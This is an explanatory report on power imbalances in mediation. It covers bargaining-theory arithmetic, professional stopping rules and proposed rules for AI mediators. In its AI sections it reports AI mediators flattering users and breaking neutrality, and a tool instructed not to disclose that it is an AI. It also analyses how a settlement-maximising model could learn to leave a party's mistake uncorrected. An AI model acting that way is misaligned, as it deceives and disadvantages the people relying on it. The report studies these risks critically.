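# Protecting the weaker party when an AI system mediates a dispute

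## Mediation, unequal parties and AI mediators

In mediation, a neutral third party helps people in a dispute reach their own agreement but cannot impose one. Divorcing couples, employers, landlords, courts and online marketplaces use it, largely because it tends to be faster and cheaper than a trial. In recent years researchers have also built AI mediators, software systems that conduct all or part of a mediation. Most run on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text.

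The two sides of a dispute are rarely equally strong. A mediator who only helps people agree may help the stronger side get a deal that the weaker side would have refused if it had more money, better information or less fear. Human mediators have developed safeguards against this, and anyone who gives their work to software has to decide whether and how to keep them.

### From intake to signed agreement

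Unlike an arbitrator or a judge, a mediator cannot decide the dispute. UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, describes the mediator in its model provisions for investment disputes as a third person "lacking the authority to impose a solution upon the parties". In arbitration, the parties agree to accept a private person's decision. The arbitrator hears both sides, and the ruling generally replaces a trial. According to the Hawaii State Judiciary's *When You Have Disputes, There are Choices!*, the ruling is almost always binding, with limited rights of appeal. A judge does not need the parties' agreement, and a defendant who ignores a lawsuit can lose it. In mediation, the rules of evidence do not apply, nobody rules on who is right, and a party who dislikes every offer can leave. If mediation does not settle a lawsuit, the case stays on track for trial, according to the Hawaii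 State Judiciary's *Dispute Resolution Procedures*.

Protecting the weaker party starts before the parties meet. In a divorce, the mediator first does an intake with the participants and explains what to expect, according to DivorceNet's *The Stages of Divorce Mediation*. Intake is a good time to learn whether one side is afraid of the other or cannot follow the paperwork, but many mediators skip it. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) cites a 2022 survey of over 1,000 mediators in which 34% had no substantive contact with the parties before the first session in civil cases, and 61% had none in family cases, where hidden abuse is the greater worry.

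*The Mediation Process and Dispute Resolution*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, uses an invented case to show the steps of a mediation. A consulting firm wants $35,000 from a printing company for extra work on a training project, and the printer refuses to pay. The mediator introduces everyone and sets ground rules. Each side gives its account without interruption, and then they talk together, but the discussion turns into an argument about who was to blame for the bad training. The mediator then holds caucuses, which are private sessions with one party at a time. The printer's representatives admit that the company is in financial distress and cannot pay the bill, and the consultants admit that they are worried about their reputation. Neither side had said so in front of the other. They settle when the printer agrees to pay $17,500 and promises not to malign the firm.

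Practice varies on whether a mediator may repeat what a party says in caucus. According to the University of Strathclyde's *What Happens at a Mediation Session*, the mediator passes on nothing without permission. The Program on Negotiation says mediators often, but not always, promise confidentiality. Sonoma County Superior Court, in California, expects mediators to explain their own practice to all participants.

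If the parties agree, the mediator or a lawyer writes down the terms and both sides sign. Until then, neither side owes the other anything. For example, under the agreement to mediate used by USPS, the American postal service, nothing said or done in the session binds a participant without a written settlement. *Mediation Sessions*, from the City of Bainbridge Island in Washington State, tells parties that they may file the signed document with the court as a binding contract and advises them to have lawyers review it. But the Oregon Judicial Department warns that a mediated agreement does not end a court case until it becomes part of a judgment.

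A mediation that ends without agreement has reached an impasse. The mediator then sums up where things stand and may discuss what each side will do instead. A party's best option without a settlement is called its BATNA, or best alternative to a negotiated agreement. The settlements that both parties prefer to their BATNAs make up the bargaining range. Sometimes the range is empty, and impasse is then the right result because any settlement would leave at least one party worse off than walking away. Stephen Goldberg, a law professor cited by the Program on Negotiation, says about 80% of dispute mediations end in a resolution. That figure doesn't show how many of the settlements were better for both parties than their BATNAs, which is what matters for the weaker party.

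Mediators also differ in how much of their own opinion they give. In facilitative mediation, as the American law firm Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney describes it, someone neutral about the outcome helps the parties negotiate. An evaluative mediator gives an opinion of the case, suggests settlement terms or predicts how a court might rule. These labels became common through a grid for classifying mediators that Riskin (1996) proposed in *Understanding Mediators' Orientations, Strategies, and Techniques*. Many mediators and trainers still treat them as rival models, one good and one bad, which Wolters Kluwer's *We Should Replace Mediation Models with a Unified Conceptual Framework* calls very misleading. Practice is more mixed. Mediators in Hawaii's courts, for example, often give no overall opinion of a case, yet part of their job is to probe the strengths and weaknesses of each side's legal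 position.

Evaluation has both benefits and risks for a weaker party. Someone without a lawyer may learn from an evaluative mediator that she has a good claim, but the mediator may be wrong, and she has nobody to check with.

### Where the imbalance comes from

A power imbalance is a difference in the parties' ability to influence the outcome. Narine's *Power Imbalances in Mediation* reproduces two lists of its sources from the literature on divorce, one of ten items by Diane Neumann and one of eight by Joan Kelly. The items range from income to self-esteem and cognitive style. Considering five sources is enough in most disputes.

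Money is the most obvious source of unequal bargaining power. A wife with little income of her own cannot wait out a long divorce, so she settles early for less than the law would have given her. The richer party often has more information too. A husband who ran the household's finances knows what accounts exist, while his wife does not know which documents to ask for. A party's alternatives to settling may matter more than anything on Narine's two lists, which omit them. A customer whose card company will refund a broken washing machine can easily reject the shop's offer of a 10% discount, but a customer who paid cash has no such refund to fall back on.

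Skill in mediation comes mostly from practice. A company's lawyer may mediate employment claims every month against workers who have never seen a mediation. The company is then a repeat player, a party that takes part in many similar disputes, and the worker is a one-shot party. Fear can also weaken a party's position. A mother may agree to whatever visiting schedule her former partner proposes because she remembers what happened the last time she refused him. Such fear often comes from coercive control, a pattern of threats, surveillance, isolation or financial restriction by which one person dominates another, with or without physical violence.

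Power can shift with the topic, and it doesn't help people who don't know they have it. Narine's example is a mistreated employee who could damage his employer's reputation by suing or talking to the press. If this never occurs to him, he will probably take what the company offers.

Narine, drawing on work by Jordi Agustí-Panareda, disagrees with critics who conclude from all this that unequal parties should go to court instead of mediating. On this view, equal power does not ensure a good negotiation, since evenly matched opponents tend to stay hostile for longer. A strong party that overreaches makes the other side suspicious and may lose the deal. The same imbalances also exist in court, where the richer side still has the better lawyers and plaintiffs in American employment discrimination cases win at about half the rate of other plaintiffs.

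The comparison with court seems the best of these arguments, because it measures mediation against an alternative the weaker party actually has. The argument about overreaching is much weaker, because it assumes that the weaker party is free to turn down a bad offer, and fear takes that freedom away. Narine also reports that women in custody and divorce mediation felt they had equal influence over the terms. This is some evidence in mediation's favor, but a person who never learned about a spouse's second bank account could report the same.

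### A dispute over a deposit

Most real disputes, including small ones, combine several of these sources. In an invented example, a tenant moves out of a flat after two years. The landlord refuses to return any of her $2,000 deposit because of stains on the carpet and a chipped kitchen counter. She replies that the stains are ordinary wear and that the chip was there when she moved in. She has some photographs from that week, but none shows the counter clearly.

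The landlord owns several dozen flats and has argued about deposits many times, but the tenant never has. He has the $2,000 until the dispute is resolved, and she needs it for the deposit on her next flat. She would also like a reference from him. If they do not settle, she can sue in small claims court, where a judge could award her all of the money, part of it or nothing. Both of them would spend time and money on the case.

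In Hawaii, a mediator would usually meet the two parties at the courthouse on the day of the trial, generally for free. This is convenient but leaves little time for a proper intake beforehand or legal advice afterwards.

### The safeguards

A careful mediator has six ways to protect someone in the tenant's position, or in a much worse one. They come in roughly this order:

1. Screening: the mediator questions each party in private, before the first session and again during the process, to find abuse, fear or incapacity that would prevent free consent.
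2. Separate sessions: the mediator sees the parties alone in caucus or, in shuttle mediation, keeps them apart throughout and carries messages between them.
3. Reality-testing: the mediator asks questions that help a party compare a proposed settlement with her actual BATNA.
4. The right to withdraw: either party may leave at any time without penalty.
5. The duty to terminate: the mediator must end a mediation that cannot go on fairly or safely.
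6. Advice and cooling-off: each party gets time to consult a lawyer or other adviser before the agreement binds or, in a cooling-off period, a fixed time afterwards in which to cancel it.

The safeguards on this list protect the tenant's ability to understand what she is agreeing to and to refuse it. This is a more modest aim than equal power, since the safeguards don't give her more money or make her photographs clearer.

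### What an AI mediator takes over

Writers on online dispute resolution have long called technology the "fourth party", a term that *The Roles AI Is (and Should Be) Playing in Dispute Resolution* (Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy) traces to Ethan Katsh and Janet Rifkin. The technology may support the human third party or replace them. For any particular system, it is useful to ask which decisions have moved from the human to the software. *Robots in the Middle* (Tan, Westermann and colleagues, 2024) divides a mediator's intervention into two decisions, what kind of intervention to make and what words to use. A mediator also decides when to step in and whether the mediation should continue.

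An assistant to a human mediator does not fully take over any of these. In *LLMediator*, Westermann, Savelka and Benyekhlef (2023) describe an experimental platform of the same name, which they built on the now long-superseded GPT-4 and which has two such functions. In one, the human mediator presses a button and the model reads the last ten messages and drafts a reply, which the mediator can send, edit or ignore. The mediator still decides, but Westermann and colleagues worry that a ready-made draft could anchor people to one approach when another would have been better.

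The platform's other assistant function scans the parties' messages for inflammatory words and suggests a calmer version, and the sender chooses which one to send. This is probably harmless in most cases, but it can weaken a party's bargaining position. In one published example, someone with an unrepaired water leak writes that the other side must fix it or "I will see you in court!". The suggested rewrite says it would be great to find a solution "before considering legal action". This removes the insult but also most of the threat to sue, which may be the strongest leverage available to a tenant with few other sources of power.

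A preparation tool talks with one party in private before the mediation. Bergen and Kraus built one from four modules, each running on GPT-4o. One module predicts the user's priorities, another holds the conversation, a third checks each message before it is sent, and the last writes a report for the human mediator. The conversation takes about ten minutes. In the deposit case, the tenant could complete it on her phone the evening before the mediation.

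A human mediator still runs the joint session, but the software has already selected what to ask a party and which of her answers the mediator will read about. Bergen and Kraus do not intend the tool to replace a mediator, and they list summaries that misrepresent a party's interests among the risks. Their instructions also tell the model to introduce itself as the user's mediator and not to mention being an AI unless the user asks, which is odd for a process that depends on informed consent.

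The tool itself can provide some protection. In a first test with students preparing for an imaginary dispute between roommates, 36.6% of the AI's messages affirmed the user, against 18.9% for human mediators. Bergen and Kraus then told the model to push back more and added a reality-testing phase, in which it asks how likely a hoped-for result is and what the backup plan would be. In a new group of only 22 students, the rate fell to 16.8%. Less flattery is welcome, but neither test included an actual negotiation.

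The most ambitious systems run the mediation themselves. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, tested one by comparing disputes that had an AI mediator, a novice human mediator or no mediator. LLMediator has an experimental mode that sends the model's draft straight to both parties, so the software chooses the intervention and the words. It could also choose when to intervene, for instance after a silence or an angry exchange, although Westermann and colleagues had it intervene only when a party asked.

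When no human reviews an AI mediator's drafts, its mistakes reach the parties. Westermann and colleagues told the model to remain neutral, but in a dispute over a camera that broke in the post, it wrote that part of the responsibility lay in the packaging, which was the seller's job. A human mediator could have deleted that sentence, but in the autonomous mode both parties would have read it as the mediator's view of the case.

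The remaining decision is whether to continue the mediation. LLMediator instructs its model in a few sentences to guide the parties towards a settlement acceptable to both, stay in the mediator's role and take no side. The instructions don't mention screening, seeing a party alone or stopping. Tan and colleagues gave their model thirteen types of intervention from a guide by Canada's Department of Justice. These include holding caucuses and helping the parties weigh alternatives to settlement, but not ending the mediation. Both systems are research prototypes, and a developer could add the missing instructions in an afternoon, but getting a model to recognise from chat text alone when they apply is likely to be much harder.

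## Bargaining theory: how unequal power changes a settlement

Developers can't specify when an AI mediator should apply a safeguard until someone has worked out what goes wrong without it. Bargaining theory helps by reducing a negotiation to a few quantities, and different kinds of unequal power change different quantities. Three tenants may accept the same low settlement but need different help, because one has a weak claim, another underestimates a strong claim, and the third is afraid to press a strong claim.

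### The Nash bargaining solution

The theory goes back to 1950, when John Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem*, derived a single solution from a few general assumptions about how people behave. Roth (1977) restates the set-up in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*. Each feasible agreement is a point showing its value to each of two players. S is the set of all such points, and the point s shows what the players get under the status quo. In a dispute, s is the value to each party of its best alternative to a negotiated agreement (BATNA).

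Nash's solution is the agreement that maximizes the product of the two players' gains over what each would get without an agreement. Multiplying favors balanced gains, since gains of 5 and 5 give a product of 25, while gains of 9 and 1 give only 9.

The product looks arbitrary, but it is the only rule that meets four conditions:

1. The players leave no agreement on the table that would help one of them without hurting the other.
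2. Players in identical positions get identical results.
3. The units in which anyone measures a player's utility make no difference.
4. Removing options that the players would not have chosen makes no difference either.

Roth found that he could replace the first condition with individual rationality and still get Nash's result. Individual rationality roughly requires that nobody ends up worse off than under the status quo. This assumption needs particular attention in mediation, because a confused or frightened party may accept a settlement that leaves them worse off.

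In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1950) derived a solution both from conditions like these and from a model of the negotiation itself. The result can therefore serve as a standard for dividing a gain or as a prediction of what bargainers will do. With unequal parties it is safer as a prediction, because even an equal split of the gain may be unfair when it starts from very unequal BATNAs.

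When the dispute is only about money, the solution is easy to calculate. Let x be what the landlord pays the tenant, T her BATNA, and L what he expects to lose if they don't settle. The bargaining range runs from T to L, and the Nash solution is the x that maximizes

(x − T) × (L − x)

which is the midpoint, (T + L) / 2. Bargainers who differ in skill or patience may not split the gain equally, so economists often use a more general form:

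x = T + a(L − T)

Here a is the tenant's share of the gain, from 0 to 1. The midpoint is the case where a is one half.

### The deposit dispute in numbers

Suppose the tenant has a 70% chance of winning her full $2,000 in small claims court. She would spend $300 on fees and lost wages, and the landlord would spend $200. Her BATNA is worth 70% of $2,000 minus $300, or $1,100. The landlord expects to lose $1,400 in the judgment plus his $200 in costs, so he would pay up to $1,600 to avoid court. The bargaining range is therefore $500, the total they would spend on the case. An equal split gives her $1,350 and leaves each of them $250 better off than they would expect to be after a trial.

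Every $1 drop in the tenant's BATNA lowers the midpoint by 50 cents. *Against Settlement* (Fiss, 1984), a Yale law professor's attack on the movement to settle more lawsuits, describes three ways a lack of money weakens a party's position. One is that a poor plaintiff may need the money immediately. If the tenant has to borrow for her next deposit while she waits for a hearing, and the loan costs her $200, her BATNA falls to $900 and the midpoint to $1,250.

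A poor plaintiff may also be unable to afford the lawsuit, including the expenses that an opponent can impose through procedural maneuvers. Fiss argues that settling doesn't spare her these costs, because the defendant can estimate them and deduct them from his offer. In the deposit dispute, the landlord would offer $1,400 minus $300, or $1,100, which is exactly the tenant's BATNA. Fiss's argument therefore amounts to assuming that the landlord keeps the whole gain (a = 0). With an equal split, she would bear half of her own costs and recover half of his. Fiss's argument is probably too strong as a general rule, but it is more plausible against a landlord who has been through dozens of these disputes. Marc Galanter's theory of repeat players explains the advantage that such a landlord has.

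So far the tenant has made no mistake and the landlord has not threatened her. She settles for less than she would if she were richer, but she still does at least as well by settling as by suing. A mediator cannot do much more for her without taking her side.

### When the tenant misjudges her case

In Fiss's other mechanism, a poorer party may be less able to gather and analyze the information she needs to predict the result of a trial. Suppose the tenant looks at her blurry photographs of the kitchen and decides that her chance of winning is 30%, when it is really 70%. She then thinks her BATNA is $600 minus $300, or $300. If the landlord still expects to lose $1,600 and realizes how pessimistic she is, the midpoint falls to $950. She accepts, and gets $150 less than suing was really worth to her.

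Satisfaction surveys call for caution because the tenant would probably be happy with the deal. By her own reckoning she has gained $650, while a tenant who knew the strength of her case would have gained only $250.

Reality-testing can correct this. In caucus, the mediator asks what each side would have to prove, whether the landlord has any record of the counter's condition when she moved in, and what the court has done in similar cases. If her estimate returns to 70%, the midpoint returns to $1,350. Even a partial correction helps, because the midpoint exceeds her true BATNA of $1,100 once she puts her chance above 45%.

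The questions are useful only if someone can answer them accurately. If a mediator wrongly persuades the tenant that she has a 97% chance of winning, her perceived BATNA rises to $1,640. That is more than the landlord will pay, so they go to court over a dispute they could have settled.

### When the landlord makes a threat

Suppose the tenant judges her chances correctly, but the landlord has threatened to give her a bad reference if she sues. She expects this to cost her $500, perhaps because she would have to rent a more expensive flat. Her BATNA falls to $600 and the midpoint to $1,100. The landlord pays her $250 less because of the threat, and he never has to carry it out because she settles.

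Reality-testing, in which the mediator asks her what will happen if she leaves without a deal, doesn't help her here. Without one, she will be left with about $600, so $1,100 is a good offer by comparison, and careful questioning will only make her surer that she should take it. The questioning might help if the landlord is bluffing, but if he isn't, she is right to fear leaving without a deal.

The mediator would not detect the threat by looking at the settlement. Without the threat, suing would have been worth $1,100 to her, so a mediator who knew how strong her case was but did not know about the reference would see an offer at the low end of the reasonable range. Her manner may not reveal the threat either. StopVAW, a website on violence against women, warns that battered women routinely weigh the risks of not complying with a partner's demands, and may do so in mediation without appearing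 afraid.

The mediator therefore has to question each participant in private. The Ontario Association for Family Mediation's *Policy on Intimate Partner Violence and Power Imbalances* (1994, last revised in 2022) requires a private interview with each participant before mediation and further screening until it ends. The mediator may then change the process, for instance by switching to shuttle mediation. If a participant still cannot mediate safely, competently and without fear or coercion, the mediator must end the mediation.

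Neither step restores the missing $500 by itself. If the mediator discovers the threat and stops, the tenant gets her BATNA of $600 instead of a settlement of $1,100, so termination leaves her financially worse off. The case for terminating must be that somebody outside the mediation can remove the threat, or that a mediator should not help make a coerced deal look voluntary. OAFM tells mediators who terminate to consider referring participants to crisis lines, the police and family law resources, which fits the first reason.

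These reasons seem strong enough when violence is involved. In the deposit dispute, with the tenant's consent, the mediator might first try to get the landlord to promise in writing, before anyone discusses money, that he will give an honest reference whether or not she sues. If the promise is enforceable, her BATNA goes back to $1,100. If he refuses, the mediation probably should not continue.

### A mediator who gains from the tenant's mistake

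When the tenant underestimates her chances, the range that the parties perceive widens from $500 to $1,300. A mediator whose pay or reputation depends only on reaching agreements benefits from the wider range, and so has a reason not to correct her mistake.

In Nash's model, the width of the bargaining range would not affect whether the parties settle, since two players who know each other's positions settle whenever there is something to gain. But real parties hide their limits. Suppose a mediator who knows neither limit proposes a random figure between $0 and $2,000, and each side accepts anything better than its perceived BATNA. They settle 25% of the time when their beliefs are accurate. The tenant's mistake raises that rate to 65%, and the landlord's threat raises it to 50%.

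This mediator would still do some reality-testing, but mostly with parties who are too hopeful. A tenant who is certain she will win thinks her BATNA is $1,700, which leaves no bargaining range, so the mediator has a reason to point out the weaknesses in her photographs. It has no such reason to tell a pessimistic tenant that her photographs are better than she thinks. An evaluator who only counted reality-testing questions would miss this difference. The evaluator would learn more by giving the mediator both kinds of party and checking whether it corrects both.

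An AI mediator could develop the same tendency without anyone intending it, if its developer trained it to maximize settlements or chose between versions by settlement rate. Scoring deals by the parties' combined gains would not solve the problem. Measured from the true BATNAs, the $950 deal leaves the tenant $150 worse off and the landlord $650 better off, a combined gain of $500, which is the same as for the $1,350 deal. A scoring formula has to measure each party's gain separately, against what that party could really have got elsewhere.

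### What each safeguard acts on

Mediators use the term "power imbalance" for several different things. In *Power and Mediation*, Cohen distinguishes four: one party has a much worse BATNA, one has less information, one is intimidating or abusing the other, or one can present a case more convincingly. In the model, these correspond, in order, to T, the tenant's estimate of T, a threat that lowers T, and her share a. The six safeguards affect some of these terms more than others.

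| Safeguard | What it acts on | Tenant who misjudges her case | Tenant under threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | The hidden threat that lowers T | Little effect, unless it reveals that she cannot follow the process | Reveals the threat, so that someone can act on it |
| Separate sessions | Her share a, and what each side will disclose | Lets her admit her doubts in private | Lets her mention the threat, but does not remove it |
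| Reality-testing | Her estimate of T | Can restore the $1,350 midpoint | Confirms that $1,100 is better than $600 |
| Right to withdraw | T as a minimum that she can insist on | Of little use until she knows what T is | The threat puts a $500 price on leaving to sue |
| Duty to terminate | Whether the parties reach any x at all | Needed if she cannot understand her options | Prevents a coerced deal, but T stays at $600 until someone removes the threat |
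| Advice and cooling-off | Her estimate of T, before or after she signs | She can refuse or cancel when she learns that $950 is too low | Helps if an adviser can deal with the threat |

Separate sessions can also increase the total gain. If the tenant tells the mediator in caucus that a good reference would be worth $200 to her, and the landlord can honestly write one at no cost, the gain from settling rises from $500 to $700. An equal split then gives her $1,250 and the reference, worth $1,450 in total, and the landlord pays $100 less than before. But the mediator also learns in caucus how badly she wants the reference, and disclosing that to the landlord would weaken her position.

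Most of the safeguards do nothing about the first item on Cohen's list, a BATNA that is low for ordinary reasons. Advice is a partial exception, because a free lawyer might improve the tenant's chances in court or reduce her costs. Fiss doubts that such help equalizes the parties. Lawyers paid from the winnings take a large share and accept only certain kinds of cases, and he describes public funding for civil legal services in 1984 as extremely limited.

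### The case against informal settlement

Fiss compares settlement to plea bargaining because in both, consent is often coerced and justice may not be done. He admits that money distorts trials too, but a judge can ask questions, call witnesses and invite outsiders to take part. Fiss expects these measures to achieve little, but he thinks settlement lacks even these. This is a little unfair to mediation, since a good mediator does ask questions, though a mediator cannot order a landlord to produce an inspection report.

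Fiss also objects that settlement can hurt people outside the bargain. He holds that courts exist to interpret and enforce public values as well as to end quarrels, and a settlement leaves the court no chance to interpret or enforce them. The deposit model has no term for this loss. If the tenant accepts $1,350, no court rules on whether the landlord may charge for worn carpets, so his other tenants never find out. An AI mediator that settled thousands of such disputes would add to the loss, even if every tenant got a fair amount.

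A year after Fiss, *Fairness and Formality*, by Richard Delgado and three co-authors, raised the problem of prejudice. It advised members of minorities facing opponents of higher status or power to choose formal adjudication, and argued that courts should not force them into informal proceedings. In the model, prejudice could reduce a party's share even when she knows her BATNA and nobody has threatened her. Reality-testing would not correct that, because a deal can be better for her than court and still give her far less of the gain than someone else would have received.

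Trina Grillo's *The Mediation Alternative* (1991) extended the criticism to divorce. By OAFM's account, Grillo argued that mediation can harm women by playing down their rights and the context of the dispute, by making it harder to hold men accountable for what they have done, and by treating unequal parties as formally equal. The point about rights fits the model closely, because the tenant's legal claim is the source of her BATNA. A mediator who steers the conversation away from who is legally right and towards the future may draw it away from her main source of power. An AI tool that softens a tenant's threats to sue could have the same effect, message by message.

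### The defenders' replies

Mediation's defenders mostly accept that these things happen but deny that they are inevitable. Joan Kelly's 1995 article on power imbalance in divorce mediation, which Narine summarizes, recommends remedies. If one spouse usually defers to the other, the mediator asks her to evaluate his proposals and asks him to explain how they would work for both of them. If the finances confuse her, the mediator slows down, writes the figures on a flipchart, holds separate sessions or refers her to an outside consultant. Much of this amounts to reality-testing and advice. It should work well for a spouse who misjudges her position, but much less well for one who has good reason to be afraid.

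Defenders of mediation rely on screening to deal with fear. *Power Balancing in Mediation* describes a common position in the literature: mediation is wrong for very large imbalances, but mediators may be able to correct smaller ones. Someone then has to tell the two apart. Fiss doubted that anyone could sort lawsuits in advance into those fit for settlement and those that need a judge, because the problems come from factors like the parties' wealth, which are harder to identify than the subject of the case. OAFM is more confident. It requires mediators to use a formal process or screening tool, and says that research since 2007 supports well-designed mediation as a safe process with results as favorable as a court's. OAFM is an association of mediators, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but researchers can test the claim.

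The defenders also object to deciding on the weaker party's behalf. Narine reports that when Alaska barred victims of abuse from mediating disputes over visits to children, some of them were angry at being excluded. This is a good argument against a blanket ban. It has less force where a court or a company's terms of service push people into mediation, since those people did not choose it either. *Three Things To Be Against (2010)*, looking back at Fiss's article, wants a more nuanced treatment of many of his issues, and has little patience with the "ADR evangelists" who regard settlement as an almost unquestioned good. (ADR, or alternative dispute resolution, covers mediation, arbitration and other substitutes for a trial.)

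Bargaining theory cannot resolve the disagreement between defenders and critics. A party who knows her BATNA and is free to leave never does worse by settling, as the defenders argue, but the critics reply that many weaker parties don't know their BATNAs or aren't free to leave. Both positions are consistent with the arithmetic, which gives no estimate of how many real tenants underestimate their claims or how many landlords make threats. The arithmetic also assumes a 70% chance, which nobody in an actual dispute would know, and an equal split, which real bargainers may not reach. It shows what reality-testing would achieve if it worked, but trials and field studies are needed to find out whether mediators can do it well enough to change anyone's mind.

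Researchers disagree even about the existing evidence on court and its alternatives. Delgado (2017) says in *The Unbearable Lightness of Alternative Dispute Resolution* that large controlled studies have confirmed the early warnings, and that minorities, women and the poor do better in court even after allowing for its higher costs. Gilat Bachar and Deborah Hensler asked whether alternative dispute resolution encourages prejudice and bias, and the title of their article says that we still don't know (discussed in Shack 2018, *The Role of Prejudice and Bias in ADR*).

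## Professional codes: ending a mediation and the right to withdraw

A tenant who would settle only because she is afraid to sue needs either a mediator who will stop the mediation or a safe way to leave it. Mediators' professional bodies have written rules on both. These rules are meant for human mediators and leave much to their judgment, so a developer can't copy them straight into software. They are still a good place to start because they cover when a mediator must stop even if both parties want to continue.

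### What a mediator must do and may do

Two relevant American codes are the *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (American Arbitration Association, American Bar Association and Association for Conflict Resolution, 2005), which cover disputes of every kind, and the *Model Standards for Family and Divorce Mediation* (Association of Family and Conciliation Courts, 2025), which cover family disputes. In both, "shall" marks a rule the mediator must follow, and "should" marks one the mediator may depart from only for very strong reasons.

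In England and Wales, family mediators follow the Family Mediation Council's *Code of Practice for Family Mediators* (2025). Mediators and providers adopt the European *Code of Conduct* for mediators voluntarily, according to New Law Journal. Ontario's family mediators have the OAFM policy on violence and power imbalances.

| Code | The mediator must | The mediator may or should |
|---|---|---|
| US general standards (2005) | Withdraw if unable to be impartial; take "appropriate steps" on learning of domestic abuse | Choose which steps, including termination if necessary |
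| US family standards (2025) | Suspend or terminate if a party cannot take part safely and effectively, or asks to end | Stop if a party withholds needed information, or if the deal looks unconscionable or unsafe |
| European code | Inform the parties if a settlement looks illegal or unenforceable, or is unlikely | Terminate on the same grounds |
| Family Mediation Council | Refuse a case assessed as unsafe or unsuitable; end one that is no longer safe | Withdraw if the participants' plans would seriously harm a child |
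| OAFM | Terminate if, even with changes to the process, a participant cannot mediate safely, competently and without fear | Pause for counselling or safety planning |

The 2005 rule on abuse requires mediators to take appropriate steps, but they could claim that either calling a short break or ending the mediation was appropriate. The Family Mediation Council gives mediators less discretion. They still judge whether a participant is safe, but once they decide that someone isn't, they must end the mediation. Software can follow a rule in this form, and an evaluator can check whether the software ended the mediation after finding that a participant was unsafe.

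The 2025 family standards are harder to program. They begin with a firm duty to stop, then list nine circumstances in which the mediator "should" do so. One is that a party is using the process "to gain an advantage". Parties seek an advantage in most negotiations, so a program that applied this literally would end nearly every case.

The European code requires mediators to consider possible power imbalances when running the process, but it does not list a party's fear as a ground for ending the mediation. Even when a settlement looks illegal, the mediator only has to inform the parties.

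American mediation standards give parties the right to withdraw, but the wording has changed over time. The 1994 general standards said that any party could withdraw at any time, according to Meyerson's commentary on their revision. The 2005 revision moved withdrawal into a list of choices covered by self-determination, which it defines as "a voluntary, uncoerced decision" based on free and informed choices. The meaning is probably the same, but the right is harder to find. The 2025 family standards are clearer, since the mediator must tell participants that they may withdraw at any time and should explain at the outset that they need no particular reason.

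### What a code is evidence of

A code shows what a profession has agreed its members should do, not whether they do it. The 2005 standards have no legal force unless a court or regulator adopts them, though their sponsors warn that they might be viewed as a standard of care, which is used to judge whether a mediator was negligent. The 2025 family standards have no legal force of their own either. The American Bar Association's House of Delegates was due to consider them in February 2026, but they do not appear in the Association's *2026 Midyear Meeting Daily Journal* (2026), which lists the House's decisions.

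Practice can differ a good deal from the written standards. Best (2026), in *Thoughts on 2005 Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators*, told a committee considering a revision of the standards that some mediators deliberately stretch a case over a full day so that it settles in the evening, when everyone is worn out. A mediator who charges by the day also has no financial reason to finish early. This is one mediator's account and includes no figures, but Best calls the practice an open secret. If she is right, some mediators do this even though the 2005 standards already forbid them to undermine self-determination for higher fees or settlement rates.

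Software doesn't get tired, so an AI mediator could keep a party negotiating until two in the morning at almost no cost to its operator. A limit on session length would be easy to add.

### Impartiality against protection

Suppose a wife is about to accept far less of the family savings than a court would give her. A mediator who tells her so helps her at her husband's expense, but staying silent lets him keep the advantage he arrived with.

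The Family Mediation Council asks its mediators to be impartial and neutral about the outcome, but also to redress any imbalance of power as far as possible. Its code mostly discourages the mediator from commenting on the wife's settlement. The mediator may not steer her by predicting what a court would do. The mediator may tell the participants that a proposal might fall outside what a court would approve, but only with their consent, which apparently lets the husband block the warning. In any case, the mediator must advise both of them to get independent legal advice before a final agreement.

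OAFM mediators must not be neutral about violence or safety, but they do not investigate whether alleged violence happened. A participant's own account is enough to justify changing the process, so the mediator can protect that participant without ruling against the other. This makes false claims easy, but a party who only wants to stop gains nothing by lying, since they can leave anyway. A party who wants delay might gain from a false claim, which is a reason to limit how long a pause can last.

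Chitashvili (2025), in *Safeguarding Self-Determination in Family Mediation*, also treats violence differently from other imbalances. For most imbalances, ending the mediation is a last resort after private sessions, outside professionals and structured questioning have failed. But when fear or abuse takes away a party's real autonomy, mediation cannot proceed. Georgian law, which Chitashvili discusses, goes further by prohibiting mediation in cases involving domestic violence, while mediators in Ontario may continue with a modified process.

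A draft code from IMI (2024), an international mediation body, does not rank a mediator's duties. When duties conflict, the mediator must look for a course of action that satisfies all of them. If there is none, the mediator must end the mediation with as little harm as possible.

The most convincing answer is that a mediator stays impartial by applying the same protective rules to both parties, even if only one turns out to need them. The mediator asks each party privately whether they are afraid and urges both to see a lawyer. This works less well for the tenant who underestimates her claim, because a frank assessment of her chances would help only her. Her low settlement is neither illegal nor unconscionable, so none of these codes clearly requires a mediator to stop it, and she has to rely on reality-testing and outside advice.

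### Stopping rules for an AI mediator

Recent texts mention AI mostly as a tool for human mediators. Under the 2025 family standards, the definition of technology includes large language models, and the mediator should make sure that technology enhances the process rather than defines it. In April, UMass Amherst (2026) announced guidance on AI from two online dispute resolution bodies, addressed to judges, attorneys, mediators and arbitrators. A proposed amendment to the Utah Courts' *Rules of Court-Annexed Alternative Dispute Resolution* (2026) would extend an ethics code to the facilitators of the online process for Utah's Justice Courts.

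A developer whose software mediates alone therefore has to adapt rules meant for people. The Civil Mediation Council's draft *Code of Professional Practice for Mediators* (2026) is difficult to adapt because it is meant to guide professional judgment and deliberately avoids prescribing every step. A language model can estimate what a message means, but the developer should fix in advance what happens next. The following rules are one way to do this.

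| Trigger | Immediate response | Who can restart the mediation |
|---|---|---|
| A party asks to leave | Termination, with no question that she has to answer | That party, if the other agrees |
| A party reports abuse, a threat or fear | Pause and referral to a human | A trained human, after talking to her alone and with her consent |
| A party seems not to understand the process or an offer | Pause, a new explanation and an offer of outside help; referral if this fails | The AI mediator, once she can explain the offer in her own words |
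| A party withholds information that the other needs, or the terms look illegal or grossly one-sided | No signing, and referral to a human | A human, after both parties have had time for advice |
| The operator has a serious conflict of interest, or one party's private statements have leaked to the other | Termination, with an offer of an independent human mediator | Nobody |
| No human takes up a referral within a fixed time | Termination, with referrals to outside help | Either party may apply again for a human mediator |

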